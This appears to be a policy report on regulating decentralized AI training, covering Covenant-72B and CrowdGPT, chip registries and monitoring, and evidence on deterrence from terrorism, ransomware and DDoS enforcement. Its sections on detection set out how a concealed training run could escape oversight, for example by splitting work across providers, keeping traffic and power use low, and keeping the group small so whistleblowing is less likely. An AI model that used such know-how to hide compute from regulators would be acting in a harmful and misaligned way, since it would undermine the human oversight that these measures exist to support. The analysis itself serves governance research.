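Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centers, so almost nobody could have joined with a home computer. Their phrase "fully democratized" participation therefore overstates how open the run was. The whole run used perhaps 160 chips at a time, by Jack Clark's estimate in *ImportAI 449*, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model.

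When anyone can contribute, some people will want to be paid for work they have not done. Covenant AI addressed this with Gauntlet, software that scores contributions. It measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after adding a participant's update, and gives a higher score the more the error falls. To save time, it tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking, much as online games rank players.

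Gauntlet also detects copying. Each participant receives a particular share of the training text, so honest work should improve the model more on that share than on text picked at random. If it improves the model more on the random text, the score is negative. The software also scales down unusually large updates, so a single participant cannot push the model off course by mistake or on purpose. The best contributors receive rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. An average of 24.4 participants were active each round, and there were usually more applicants than places, so others could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

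The finished model is about as good as older models of similar size trained in conventional data centers. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, measured before any training as a chatbot. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HellaSwag has passages for which the model must choose the most sensible continuation.

| Model | How it was trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
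|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta, 2023) | Data center | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | Data center | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | Internet, approved participants | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |

The comparison with LLaMA-2 reflects well on Covenant-72B in one way, because Covenant-72B was trained on little more than half as much text. But Lidin and colleagues had better data and three more years of published methods, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. They established that slow network links and unvetted participants do not ruin a model of this size. Clark thinks the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was far from the frontier.

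CrowdGPT (2026), a volunteer project that appeared in December, comes closer to the popular idea of decentralized AI. Its stated goal is to pool a community's computers and publish the resulting model. Its first model, Crowd-v1, is free for anyone to reuse, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a single author by username. The project had plenty of willing contributors, but the one server they all needed crashed after a surge of users.

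### What such a project still depends on

CrowdGPT's crash illustrates that even if a decentralized project's contributors are scattered and replaceable, some of what the project needs is concentrated and hard to replace.

| What it needs | Who controls it | How visible it is | How easily the project can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips | A few chipmakers, then the cloud companies and firms that buy from them | High when sold, low when in use | Hard, unless consumer hardware becomes good enough |
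| Coordinator | The team that starts the run and sets its rules | High, because it has to recruit | Hard in the middle of a run |
| Validation software | Whoever runs the validator | High; its design is public | Easy to copy, but somebody trusted has to run it |
| Token payments | The blockchain network and the exchanges where people sell tokens | Payments are public, but owners' names usually are not | Moderately easy: another token, or volunteers |
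| Weight storage | Hosting companies such as Cloudflare and Hugging Face | High | Easy; many companies offer it, and anyone can keep a copy |
| Skilled engineers | The engineers and their employers | High if they publish, low if they do not | Hard, but becoming easier |

Chips are the hardest of these dependencies to avoid. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, who surveyed nearly thirty alternative AI systems, institutions and standards for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, found working alternatives to the big companies everywhere except in chip manufacturing and the largest training runs. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how people can combine chips but do not reduce the compute a model needs. Fast memory makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Publishing a model's weights does not end the dependence, because running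 the model for large numbers of users still takes specialized chips.

A method that worked on ordinary consumer hardware would change this. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of small actors could train capable models without data centers if developers could divide training into parts small enough for such machines. The volunteer models are evidence for this, but they are roughly a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, which is not evidence because it required more than consumer hardware.

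The coordinator is harder to replace than descriptions of blockchain-based training suggest. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a network that coordinates training on the Solana blockchain, which the company calls "censorship-resistant". A blockchain can record who is taking part and which round comes next, so no single server has to stay online, but it cannot decide what to do when training goes wrong.

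The Covenant-72B team made several such decisions. It lengthened the schedule when fewer participants joined than expected. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the size of each round's update, which helped. It also chose a better mixture of text for the final phase and, working outside the network, turned the raw model into a chatbot. If a government had removed this team halfway through, the contributors would probably have been left with a half-trained model, though it was openly published and somebody else could have continued training it.

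Decentralized training does not seem to depend on any particular storage provider. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through an account with Cloudflare, an American internet company, so almost all of the run's traffic passed through one firm, but other firms sell the same service. After training, copies of the model's weights are even harder to control. CrowdGPT publishes a way to check that downloaded weights are intact, so a copy from an obscure website that passes the check is as trustworthy as one from Hugging Face.

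Tokens replace the salaries and contracts that hold an ordinary project together. They also tie the project to a particular network, though that tie can break, as it did when Covenant AI and Bittensor split in 2026. A project without tokens has to rely on enthusiasm, which is more likely to last through a few weeks of volunteering than through months of running expensive servers.

Decentralized training depends on expert engineers, and this dependence is the one most likely to weaken. Nine people signed the paper on Covenant-72B, and few others have run anything comparable. But AI systems are starting to do similar work. Clark reports on a benchmark, PostTrainBench, in which AI agents had ten hours and one chip to improve a small model. By March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for an agent from the previous September and 51.1 percent for human teams. Agents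 have improved a good deal since. Adapting a small model is much easier than coordinating twenty groups of strangers for months, but if agents eventually learn to do both, recruiting or frightening a handful of experts may no longer be enough to stop a project.

### Finding the run and the people behind it

Covenant-72B and CrowdGPT both advertised, so nobody had to detect them. A project that needs strangers' computers can hardly stay secret, so a secret project has to rely on hardware from people its organizers trust. Governments therefore face the separate problems of identifying the contributors to open projects and discovering hidden ones.

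The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a twentieth of the threshold. For models above the threshold, authorities depend on developers to report their own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes. Developers could also combine hardware that falls below reporting thresholds into a training run large enough to be regulated, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That paper recommends combining chip tracking with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

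A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip from the factory onward. A registry is practical because fewer than two dozen plants made chips of this class in 2023, and Ansari judges that governments could set one up in the near term. They could add location checks, in which a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. By one estimate, such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

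A registry can trace a chip to its owner, which is useful once investigators know that the chip took part in something, but it does not show what the chip is doing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a run the size of Covenant-72B would be too small to stand out. Registries also cover everyone who owns such chips, the great majority of whom do nothing wrong, and Ansari cites warnings that oppressive governments could abuse the registries.

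Monitoring what chips are doing is harder. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide, and accuracy falls when someone splits a run among several providers. Power use is an even weaker clue. Training BLOOM, an older language model that took about as much compute as Covenant-72B, used around 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Spread over twenty sites, that is 7.5 kilowatts each, about as much as three electric kettles.

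Network traffic has the same weakness, because low-communication methods were designed to produce so little of it. The nodes of INTELLECT-1, for example, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might recognize a divided run by how much data its parts send and to which addresses, but they expect that a determined operator could disguise the pattern. Cloud companies would also have to share this traffic data with one another. Traffic monitoring would work best at a shared storage service like the one Covenant AI used, where the data comes together.

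Financial investigation is better suited to finding people. Start-ups in this field have investors and bank accounts. Projects that pay in tokens leave a public record of every payment, and an account is linked to a name when its owner sells the tokens at an exchange that checks identities. An investigator could follow this trail long after the training run has ended. Unpaid contributors leave no such trail, and a group that uses its own chips and money may leave only a record of buying the chips.

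Whistleblower rewards are of little use against an open project, whose coordinator may know the contributors only as account numbers. They could be the best measure available against a hidden project, because they do not depend on any technical trace and become more effective as the project grows. Suppose 20 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. With 70 people it is 88 percent. A reward that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise the figure for the group of 20 to 71 percent.

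People in a close group do not decide independently, and friends who share a conviction may all stay silent. Even if five people did decide independently, and each had a 3 percent chance of reporting a secret run, there would be only a 14 percent chance that any of them did. Rewards would therefore push anyone planning such a run to keep the group small. A small group can gather fewer chips without buying or renting them in quantity, and large purchases are the easiest for registries and financial investigators to notice.

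## Whether arrests, indictments and takedowns deter

Tracing the people behind a project can deter people only if the prospect of arrest changes what they do. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from terrorism and cybercrime. That evidence is thin given two decades of arrests, and a journal has retracted the most ambitious study of terrorism.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists treat the certainty and the severity of punishment separately because offenders respond much more to certainty.

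Longer sentences deter less than a higher chance of arrest, partly because people care less about distant years. If someone weighs each year in prison 20 percent less than the year before it, a five-year sentence is as bad to him as 3.4 immediate years and a ten-year sentence as bad as 4.5, so doubling the sentence makes it only a third worse. Arrest also harms him in ways that do not depend on the length of the sentence, such as the loss of his job and his good name. If he rates those harms as equal to two more years, the longer sentence is only a fifth worse than the shorter one. Doubling the chance that the police catch him would double the whole expected harm. Offenders also tend to know little about the penalties for crimes they are considering, so a legislature can raise a sentence without their noticing.

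The certainty of punishment is the product of three probabilities: that police arrest the offender, that prosecutors then charge him, and that a court then convicts him. If these are 50, 50 and 80 percent, the chance of conviction is 20 percent. According to the Home Office, British police have in some years released without charge more than half of the people they arrested under the Terrorism Act. An arrest is unpleasant even when no charge follows, but a count of arrests overstates how often offenders are punished.

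### A retracted study of Europe

*Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) examined how the probabilities of arrest, charge and conviction, along with sentence length, related to terrorism in 28 European Union member states over 16 years, using annual reports from Europol, the EU's police agency. It reported that terrorism was lower after years in which arrest and conviction were more likely. More frequent charges were associated with slightly more terrorism, and longer sentences did not reduce terrorism and may have provoked a backlash.

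This result matched what criminologists find for ordinary crime, which made it easy to believe. Even at face value, the claimed effect was small. A 1 percent rise in the arrest rate went with a 0.017 percent fall in the rate of attacks, so doubling a country's arrest rate would have prevented little more than 1 percent of attacks.

The economist Jack Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce Wolfowicz and colleagues' results from their posted data and found that much of the dataset could not be right. The variable meant to measure attacks took 292 different values in the 305 cases where a country had no attacks in a year. Across the whole dataset, that variable was slightly lower where attacks were more frequent.

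Many of the other numbers were placeholders for missing data, which the paper did not disclose. Europol gives an average sentence only for countries that have sentenced someone, and the dataset recorded zero for the rest. Luxembourg, which had no attacks, therefore appears to give convicted terrorists no prison time. Britain left the EU in 2020 and dropped out of Europol's figures, so the dataset records zero attacks, arrests and convictions there in 2021, although British police arrested 169 people for terrorism offenses that year and the courts convicted 38.

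These zeros make countries with little terrorism look lenient because their courts had no terrorists to punish. Low punishment then appears alongside low terrorism, and this alone could make longer sentences look counterproductive.

Fitzgerald concluded that at most 180 of the 420 observations were usable. He could rerun only one of the main models, and he ran two versions of it because it was unclear which variables the paper had used. In both, every estimate was at least 77.7 percent smaller than the published one. He then ran a corrected version that removed the invented zeros, measured arrests and attacks per capita, and accounted for lasting differences between countries. Only the estimate for charges was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it was no longer significant once he corrected for testing four hypotheses at once.

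Nature Human Behaviour has since retracted the study. The publications index IDEAS/RePEc lists the retraction note in the journal's February 2026 issue. That issue also carries Fitzgerald's critique, which Fitzgerald has presented as an explanation of the retraction.

In the corrected version, the estimate for arrests still pointed toward fewer attacks, but the margin of error included a modest increase. With 180 observations of a rare event, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, so this result does not show that arrests fail to deter terrorists.

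Fitzgerald identified a further problem that would remain even with clean data. Wolfowicz and colleagues defined the arrest rate as arrests divided by attacks, and most countries have no attacks in most years, so the rate is usually undefined. Where it is defined, it is often absurd. Belgium made 166 arrests per attack in 2018, a rate of 16,600 percent. If police arrested all five members of a group that carried out one attack, the rate would be 500 percent.

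Dividing arrests by attacks can also create the appearance of deterrence. Many attacks in one year lower that year's arrest rate, and years with many attacks tend to follow one another. A low arrest rate would therefore predict more terrorism even if the risk of arrest deterred no one. Wolfowicz and colleagues controlled for the previous year's attacks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

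### Israel, Canada and Sweden

*Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) reports a more favorable result, using monthly data from Israel for 2009 to 2023. Higher incarceration consistently led to fewer attacks, as did injuring attackers, but killing them had no significant effect. The study used vector autoregression, a method that predicts several quantities at once from the past values of all of them. This helps separate the effect of arrests on attacks from the effect of attacks on arrests.

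The study presents this as evidence that incarceration deters, but imprisonment also prevents attacks by holding people who would have committed them, and monthly totals of prisoners and attacks cannot separate that effect from deterrence. The study covers 177 months. If the series starts in January 2009, it ends in September 2023, just before the deadliest attack in Israel's history.

An earlier study of Israel, *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, found nearly the opposite. It compared repressive with conciliatory actions during the first Palestinian uprising, the calmer years of the Oslo peace process and the second uprising. Repressive actions never reduced attacks and sometimes increased them, while conciliatory actions reduced them, most strongly during the second uprising. In the two earlier periods, a few conciliatory actions led to more attacks, and attacks declined only as these actions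 became more numerous.

The two findings may be compatible. Imprisoning an attacker punishes him for what he did, but a curfew or a military raid on a neighborhood also punishes people who did nothing, which gives them little reason to refrain from attacks. The studies also cover different decades, and the relationship may have changed between them.

The effect of arrests on violent extremism varies by country. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compares Canada and Sweden by estimating how the risk of another incident changes after each event. It finds that arrests affected later risk differently in the two countries, and it warns against generalizing from a single place. That warning applies fairly strongly to Israel, whose conflict resembles few others.

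### LockBit and the ransomware trade

Cybercrime should be easier to study because there is much more of it. LockBit was for some years the most active ransomware group. Its core team wrote the software and ran a leak site, where it published data stolen from victims who refused to pay. Affiliates carried out the attacks and gave the core team a share of each ransom.

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries took over LockBit's servers and its leak site. They used the site to publicize the operation, and affiliates who logged in found a notice that the police now had their details. The police also disclosed that LockBit had kept data that it had promised to delete when victims paid. LockBit opened a new site within days. In May the agency said that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69.

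The figures for the trade as a whole point in several directions.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments | $1.23 billion in 2023 | $892 million in 2024, $820 million so far for 2025 |
| Victims listed on leak sites, January to March | 977 in 2024 | 2,122 in 2026 |
| Share of victims who paid | 63% in 2024 | 29% in 2025 |
| LockBit's rank among groups | 1st in 2024 | 35th in 2025, 4th in early 2026 |

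The payment totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025* gives the series since the peak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimates of the share of victims who paid. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) gives the security company's count of victims on leak sites. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* reports LockBit's fall to 35th place, and Check Point Research reports its return to fourth, with 163 victims.

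Check Point Research counted more than 70 active leak sites in early 2026. A newcomer, The Gentlemen, went from 40 victims in one quarter to 166 in the next, slightly more than LockBit. These numbers suggest that police broke one gang for about two years while the trade grew around it, but each measure has a weakness that affects this conclusion.

Payment totals rise after publication as Chainalysis identifies more of the criminals' accounts. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million, as MEXC notes. The 8 percent fall in 2025 compares that revised figure with an unrevised one. A similar revision would bring the 2025 total to about $900 million, which would eliminate the fall, and Chainalysis expects the total to approach or exceed that amount. The drop of more than a quarter between 2023 and 2024 looks more reliable.

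Counts of victims come from the gangs' leak sites, and gangs may exaggerate. The counts also depend on how many victims pay, because gangs mainly list those who refuse. If gangs listed every victim who refused and nobody else, 100 attacks would add 37 names to the sites when 63 percent of victims pay and 71 when 29 percent pay. Some of the 50 percent rise in claimed victims in 2025 may therefore reflect more refusals to pay rather than more attacks, though the payment rates are rough estimates too.

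The number of groups is the least informative measure, because a gang that closes its site and opens another under a new name counts as a new group, and affiliates often work for several gangs at once. Rankings also depend on who compiles them, and LockBit's 35th and fourth places come from two companies with different data.

### Fear, lost trust and refusal to pay

If fear had driven many criminals out of ransomware, attacks should have fallen, but the counts, though flawed, show no sign of a large fall. The clearest change is that victims became much less willing to pay. But Bashir (2026) reports that the median payment rose by 368 percent in 2025, so criminals seem to have made up part of the loss by collecting more from those who still paid.

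Refusing to pay a ransom lowers *B*, the benefit of the crime, so it counts as denial. Victims also refuse for reasons unrelated to the police, such as better backups. But the police probably contributed, because the LockBit operation produced evidence that paying does not ensure that stolen data stays private.

The operation also damaged trust among the criminals, who rely on reputation because they cannot sue one another. An affiliate who has seen a police notice on a gang's private system has reason to suspect that police are reading his messages. The collapse of a rival group, BlackCat, did similar damage. The FBI disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, and its operators shut it down the following March after a victim had apparently paid a $22 million ransom. The affiliate behind the attack complained that they had kept his share. Because BlackCat shut down within weeks of the LockBit operation,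 the fall in ransom payments during 2024 cannot be attributed to either event alone.

Seizing servers is a form of incapacitation, but LockBit's quick return shows that the seizure did little to disable the gang. The fall in its affiliates from 194 to 69 is harder to classify. Some of those who left may have given up crime out of fear, but others probably joined other gangs, and the count falls in either case.

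### Indictments without extradition

In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Russian citizen, Dmitry Khoroshev, with creating and running LockBit, in an indictment with 26 counts. They accused him of receiving at least $100 million in ransom proceeds, and the State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia does not extradite its citizens. As long as he stays there and the Russian authorities leave him alone, his chance of being punished is close to zero, so the number of counts makes little difference to him.

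An indictment can hurt Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged leader of LockBit, even without an arrest. It ends his anonymity, which is dangerous because he may have $100 million and associates who feel cheated, and it keeps him out of any country that would extradite him. The United States, Britain and Australia also imposed sanctions on him, so a victim that pays LockBit risks breaking the law. The threat of punishment then applies to the victim, whom the authorities can easily find.

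Colleagues who live outside Russia face a greater risk of arrest. In 2024 Israel arrested Rostislav Panev, a dual Russian and Israeli citizen whom the United States accuses of writing code for LockBit, and extradited him the following year. His case makes the threat of prosecution more credible than Khoroshev's does, and it gives people with similar skills a reason to avoid the work, or at least to live in Russia.

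LockBit was back among the leading ransomware groups within two years after Khoroshev was publicly named. This is some evidence that naming him had little deterrent effect, although the group might have recovered faster if the authorities had not named him.

### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

The best evidence on takedowns concerns a pettier crime, denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to the public for perhaps a few tens of dollars a month, and many of the customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Because the attacks are numerous and outsiders can record them, researchers can compare how many occurred in the weeks before and after a police operation.

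*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier and colleagues, tested whether denial-of-service attacks sold by online services called booters fell after each police action. The study used five years of attack records, gathered largely by computers posing as the badly configured servers that booters exploit to multiply their traffic. It compared weekly attack counts after each action with the level expected from a statistical model that allowed for trends and seasons.

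Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect on the number of denial-of-service attacks. Taking down a single booter, a website that sells such attacks, reduced them only briefly. Broader actions had longer effects. When the website Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with the seizure of many booter sites, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

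One result comes close to separating discouragement from incapacitation. Around the start of 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency began buying search advertisements aimed at young people looking for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The advertisements told them that using a booter is a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Advertisements don't seize servers or jail anyone, so any effect they had could not have come from incapacitation. But the campaign was not a randomized experiment, and something else may have changed in Britain at the same time.

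*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Anh Vu and colleagues, examines a larger operation. From December 2022, police in several countries seized booter sites in two waves and set up fake booters to collect the details of would-be customers. The study combines several sets of attack records, conversations on forums and Telegram, and web traffic data, including visits to the seized addresses.

More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave came back, typically within two. But the revived sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but the second had little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

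The conversations help explain what happened. Users became less confident that booters were safe to use, and some operators left the business. Vu and colleagues have direct evidence of this discouragement and lost trust, which ransomware statistics don't provide. But neither shrank the market for long, because the remaining customers found other sellers.

### Developers who use their own names

Most people who organize decentralized AI training today do not closely resemble these offenders. They publish papers under their own names, run companies and live in countries with working courts. If one of them broke a law by starting a training run, the police could find them through the project's website. Khoroshev's case has little bearing on them, except as an example of what their situation would become if they moved to a state that would not extradite them.

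The finding that certainty of punishment matters more than severity applies best here, and it favors the authorities because a mild punishment can deter if it is likely enough. Suppose a contributor expects to earn $5,000 in tokens by renting chips for a run. A $20,000 fine would deter him if he thought he had at least a 30 percent chance of paying it, and many contributors would also worry about their jobs. A threat of 20 years in prison would add little deterrence and might make juries and judges reluctant to convict.

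The British advertisements are the closest parallel for casual contributors, who may not know that a project is illegal and have little at stake in it. Such warnings cost little and could reach these contributors wherever the project recruits. Warnings would probably deter organizers less, because organizers have invested years in the work and will know the law.

Training a model with volunteers is generally legal, so for now governments usually have no law to warn decentralized AI developers about. A government that wanted to deter some projects would have to specify which ones and leave the others alone, because developers who expected prosecution at any scale would gain nothing by staying small. Publicized court cases failed to reduce booter attacks, which suggests that one exemplary trial would deter less than consistent enforcement. Prosecuting software authors also raises separate legal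 questions.

The results for takedowns apply less well to decentralized AI projects. Booters reopened their websites quickly but lost most of their visitors, because strangers could no longer find or trust them. An AI project could reopen its website just as quickly, and if it had only a few dozen serious contributors, it could send them all the new address in an afternoon. The ransomware victims' refusal to pay also has no counterpart, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm do not finance its training.

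Timing matters more for AI than for either kind of cybercrime. Taking a booter offline for six weeks spares its victims six weeks of attacks, but stopping an AI project for six weeks after it has published its weights protects no one. The same interruption during a training run may drive away contributors who rent their chips by the month.

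## Removing leaders and coordinators

Deterring contributors one by one takes a great deal of police work. States that fight militant groups have often targeted the leader instead. Capturing or killing an organization's leader is called leadership decapitation. It may incapacitate the group if nobody else can plan its operations or keep its members together. It may also deter other people, such as the leader's deputy or the leaders of similar groups, by serving as a warning.

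Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), argues that losing a leader disables a group only if the leader matters to its success and is hard to replace. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions, because their leaders avoid written rules for fear of the police and a successor has to inspire followers instead of paying them. A writer in War on the Rocks doubts that successors are so hard to find, since companies that replace a manager sometimes get a better one.

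### Three researchers, two answers

Price and the political scientists Patrick Johnston and Jenna Jordan have tested the effect of removing leaders on large numbers of groups. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) covers insurgencies. Jordan published a study of terrorist groups in 2009, and her *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) covers four times as many cases.

| Study | Cases | Who counts as a leader | Measure of success | Result |
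|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, 2012 | 204 removals among 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Top leaders | How soon the group ended | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Top leaders | End of the campaign, government victory, number of attacks | All three improved for the government |
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 removals, 1945–2004 | Top leaders and the level below | Whether the group ended within two years | Success in 17 percent of cases |
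| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 removals, 1970–2016 | Top leaders and the level below | Survival and number of attacks | No significant effect on survival |

Price borrowed his method from medicine. He treated the loss of a leader as a treatment, and compared the death rates of treated and untreated groups. The effect depended heavily on age. In his model, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by

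*e*^(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

where *t* is the group's age in years. The multiplier is 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and about 2 after twenty, by which time Price thinks there may be no real effect at all.

A government may catch a leader because his group is already falling apart and its members have started to talk, which would make the capture look like the cause of the group's collapse. Johnston tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. According to the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*, a summary of his findings, a successful attempt raised the chance that the campaign would end in the following year by about 25 percent. Governments were almost 33 percent more likely to win in years when they removed a leader than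 in years when they tried and failed.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praises this design but objects that it leaves out groups whose leaders nobody tried to remove. The data also end in 2003, before most American drone strikes.

Jordan wrote for the Combating Terrorism Center that, in her 2009 figures, 53 percent of the groups that lost leaders had collapsed, compared with 70 percent of those that never lost one. She concluded that removing leaders was often worse than doing nothing.

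That comparison is flawed because groups that last longer have more time to lose a leader. If police have a 10 percent chance of catching a group's leader in any year, the chance of losing him is 19 percent for a group that lasts two years and 88 percent for one that lasts twenty. Decapitation would therefore look harmful in such figures even if it had no effect. Price's method avoids this problem because it accounts for when each group lost its leader. The flaw may explain some of the 2009 result but is less likely to explain the 2019 one, which rests on more elaborate statistics.

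Jordan and Price also counted different people. In Jordan's 2019 data, Hamas alone accounts for 81 removals, a figure that NDU Press (2023) cites as evidence of the group's resilience. Ten of the 81 were top leaders, and the rest came from the level below. Removing a deputy presumably does less damage than removing the leader, so Jordan's average effect should be smaller than Price's even if both are right.

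Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to wait before judging whether decapitation worked. Price considers a two-year limit too strict and compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which makes patients worse before it helps. Jordan replies that only about 30 percent of the decapitated groups in Price's data ended within two years, and that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else probably caused it. Both points seem fair. Price estimates that groups last about 16 years on average, so roughly 12 percent would end in any two-year period anyway. Thirty percent is well above that, but most groups still survived the two years.

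Counting attacks instead of measuring survival has a different problem, because the counts can be badly wrong. In the set of book reviews that opens with Stephen Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside notes that Jordan's data record five attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2006. He collected 1,104 media statements that the group released that year, and more than 90 percent claimed at least one attack.

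Price and Jordan agree that removing a leader does little to a group older than about twenty years. Jordan's *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) attributes this to bureaucracy and popular support. Older groups have rules, departments and an obvious successor, and a sympathetic population gives them money and recruits. Her 2019 book adds ideology as a reason, because a religious or separatist cause does not need a particular leader to express it. Price, however, found that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, and that size made no difference.

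According to the Belfer Center's *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, which summarizes Price's study, removing drug kingpins has had little effect on the flow of drugs into the United States. The trade is profitable enough to attract a steady stream of successors despite the danger.

### Whether one group's loss warns another

Yasutaka Tominaga's 2018 study tested the warning effect directly by combining Price's data with a database of terrorist attacks. According to Poliscidata's summary, *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others*, attacks by other groups fell after a state captured a leader, and fell more among the captured leader's allies. Killing a leader did not reduce attacks overall, despite the summary's title.

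This is consistent with deterrence, but also with other explanations. A captured leader, unlike a dead one, can tell interrogators where his allies are. Allies may also lose money, training or weapons when a partner collapses. Either would reduce attacks even if nobody were more afraid.

Threats to leaders are also unlikely to achieve much when a state hunts whoever leads a group regardless of what the group does, because calling off an attack makes the leader no safer. The danger may discourage people from taking the post, but someone has usually taken it.

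Al-Qaeda in Iraq adapted to this danger. After an American air strike killed its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006, the group replaced him with a little-known bureaucrat and drew up rules for choosing successors. Whiteside argues that the rules attached authority to the office instead of the man, and that the killing helped to turn a loose front into the organized Islamic State. When American forces killed the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, the group did not publish his successor's real name, yet none of its foreign branches left.

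The record since then is mixed. Aaron Zelin, in *The Fate of Global Jihadism Today* (2026), reports a UN estimate that al-Qaeda and its affiliates have about 25,000 potential fighters, compared with some 500 operatives in 2001, though the two figures probably don't count the same kind of person. Al-Qaeda's center lost bin Laden in 2011 and has become peripheral to the movement. Its acting leader has never been announced, but its African branches threaten governments. The Islamic State claimed 1,218 attacks in 2025, 85 percent of them in Africa. In Iraq, where the group lost many leaders, it claimed only 16, down from 2,307 in 2019. But it also lost its territory there, and Jordan doubts that the killings were the main cause of that loss.

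In May 2026 an American strike in Africa killed Abu Bilal al-Minuki, who ran one of the Islamic State's regional offices. Zelin regards the strike mainly as a reminder of how little attention the United States now gives the region. The group's other branches can send money and expertise to branches under pressure, so it probably does not depend on any one regional chief.

### Leaders who can still negotiate

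An arrested leader, unlike a dead one, can accept an offer. *Leadership decapitation in civil war* (Erdoğdu 2025) traces what happened after Turkish agents captured Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), in Kenya in 1999. His war with the Turkish state had killed nearly 30,000 people.

Öcalan wanted concessions from the state, but first he had to show that he still controlled the PKK from his cell, which he did by making concessions that many of his own commanders disliked. The group declared a ceasefire, and internal disputes then weakened it. For a few years his arrest looked like a clear success, and much of the literature still cites it as one.

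Turkey, however, did not negotiate seriously. This gave Öcalan reason to side with the hardliners and support more violence, because fighting was the only way he had left to make the government negotiate. The arrest had also given the PKK two centers of leadership, one in prison and one outside, so any later settlement needed the consent of both. Erdoğdu concludes that the arrest helped to end the conflict in the short run but made it harder to end later. In 2025, after talks resumed, Öcalan called on the PKK to disband, and it announced that it would.

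Erdoğdu built the theory from this one case, and he doubts that it applies to small underground groups that no state would bargain with. Öcalan's personal authority was also unusual. Still, the case suggests that what a state does after an arrest matters about as much as the arrest. If a state gets a leader's cooperation and offers nothing in return, his followers learn that cooperating is useless.

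### The killing of nuclear scientists

States have also targeted people for what they know rather than whom they command. Jordan and Rachel Whitlark's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (Georgia Tech, 2025) counts nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. The earliest were part of the Allied and Soviet race to seize German physicists. Since 1950, most of the targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran. The largest attack came in June 2025, when Israel is believed to have killed at least 14 Iranian scientists while bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

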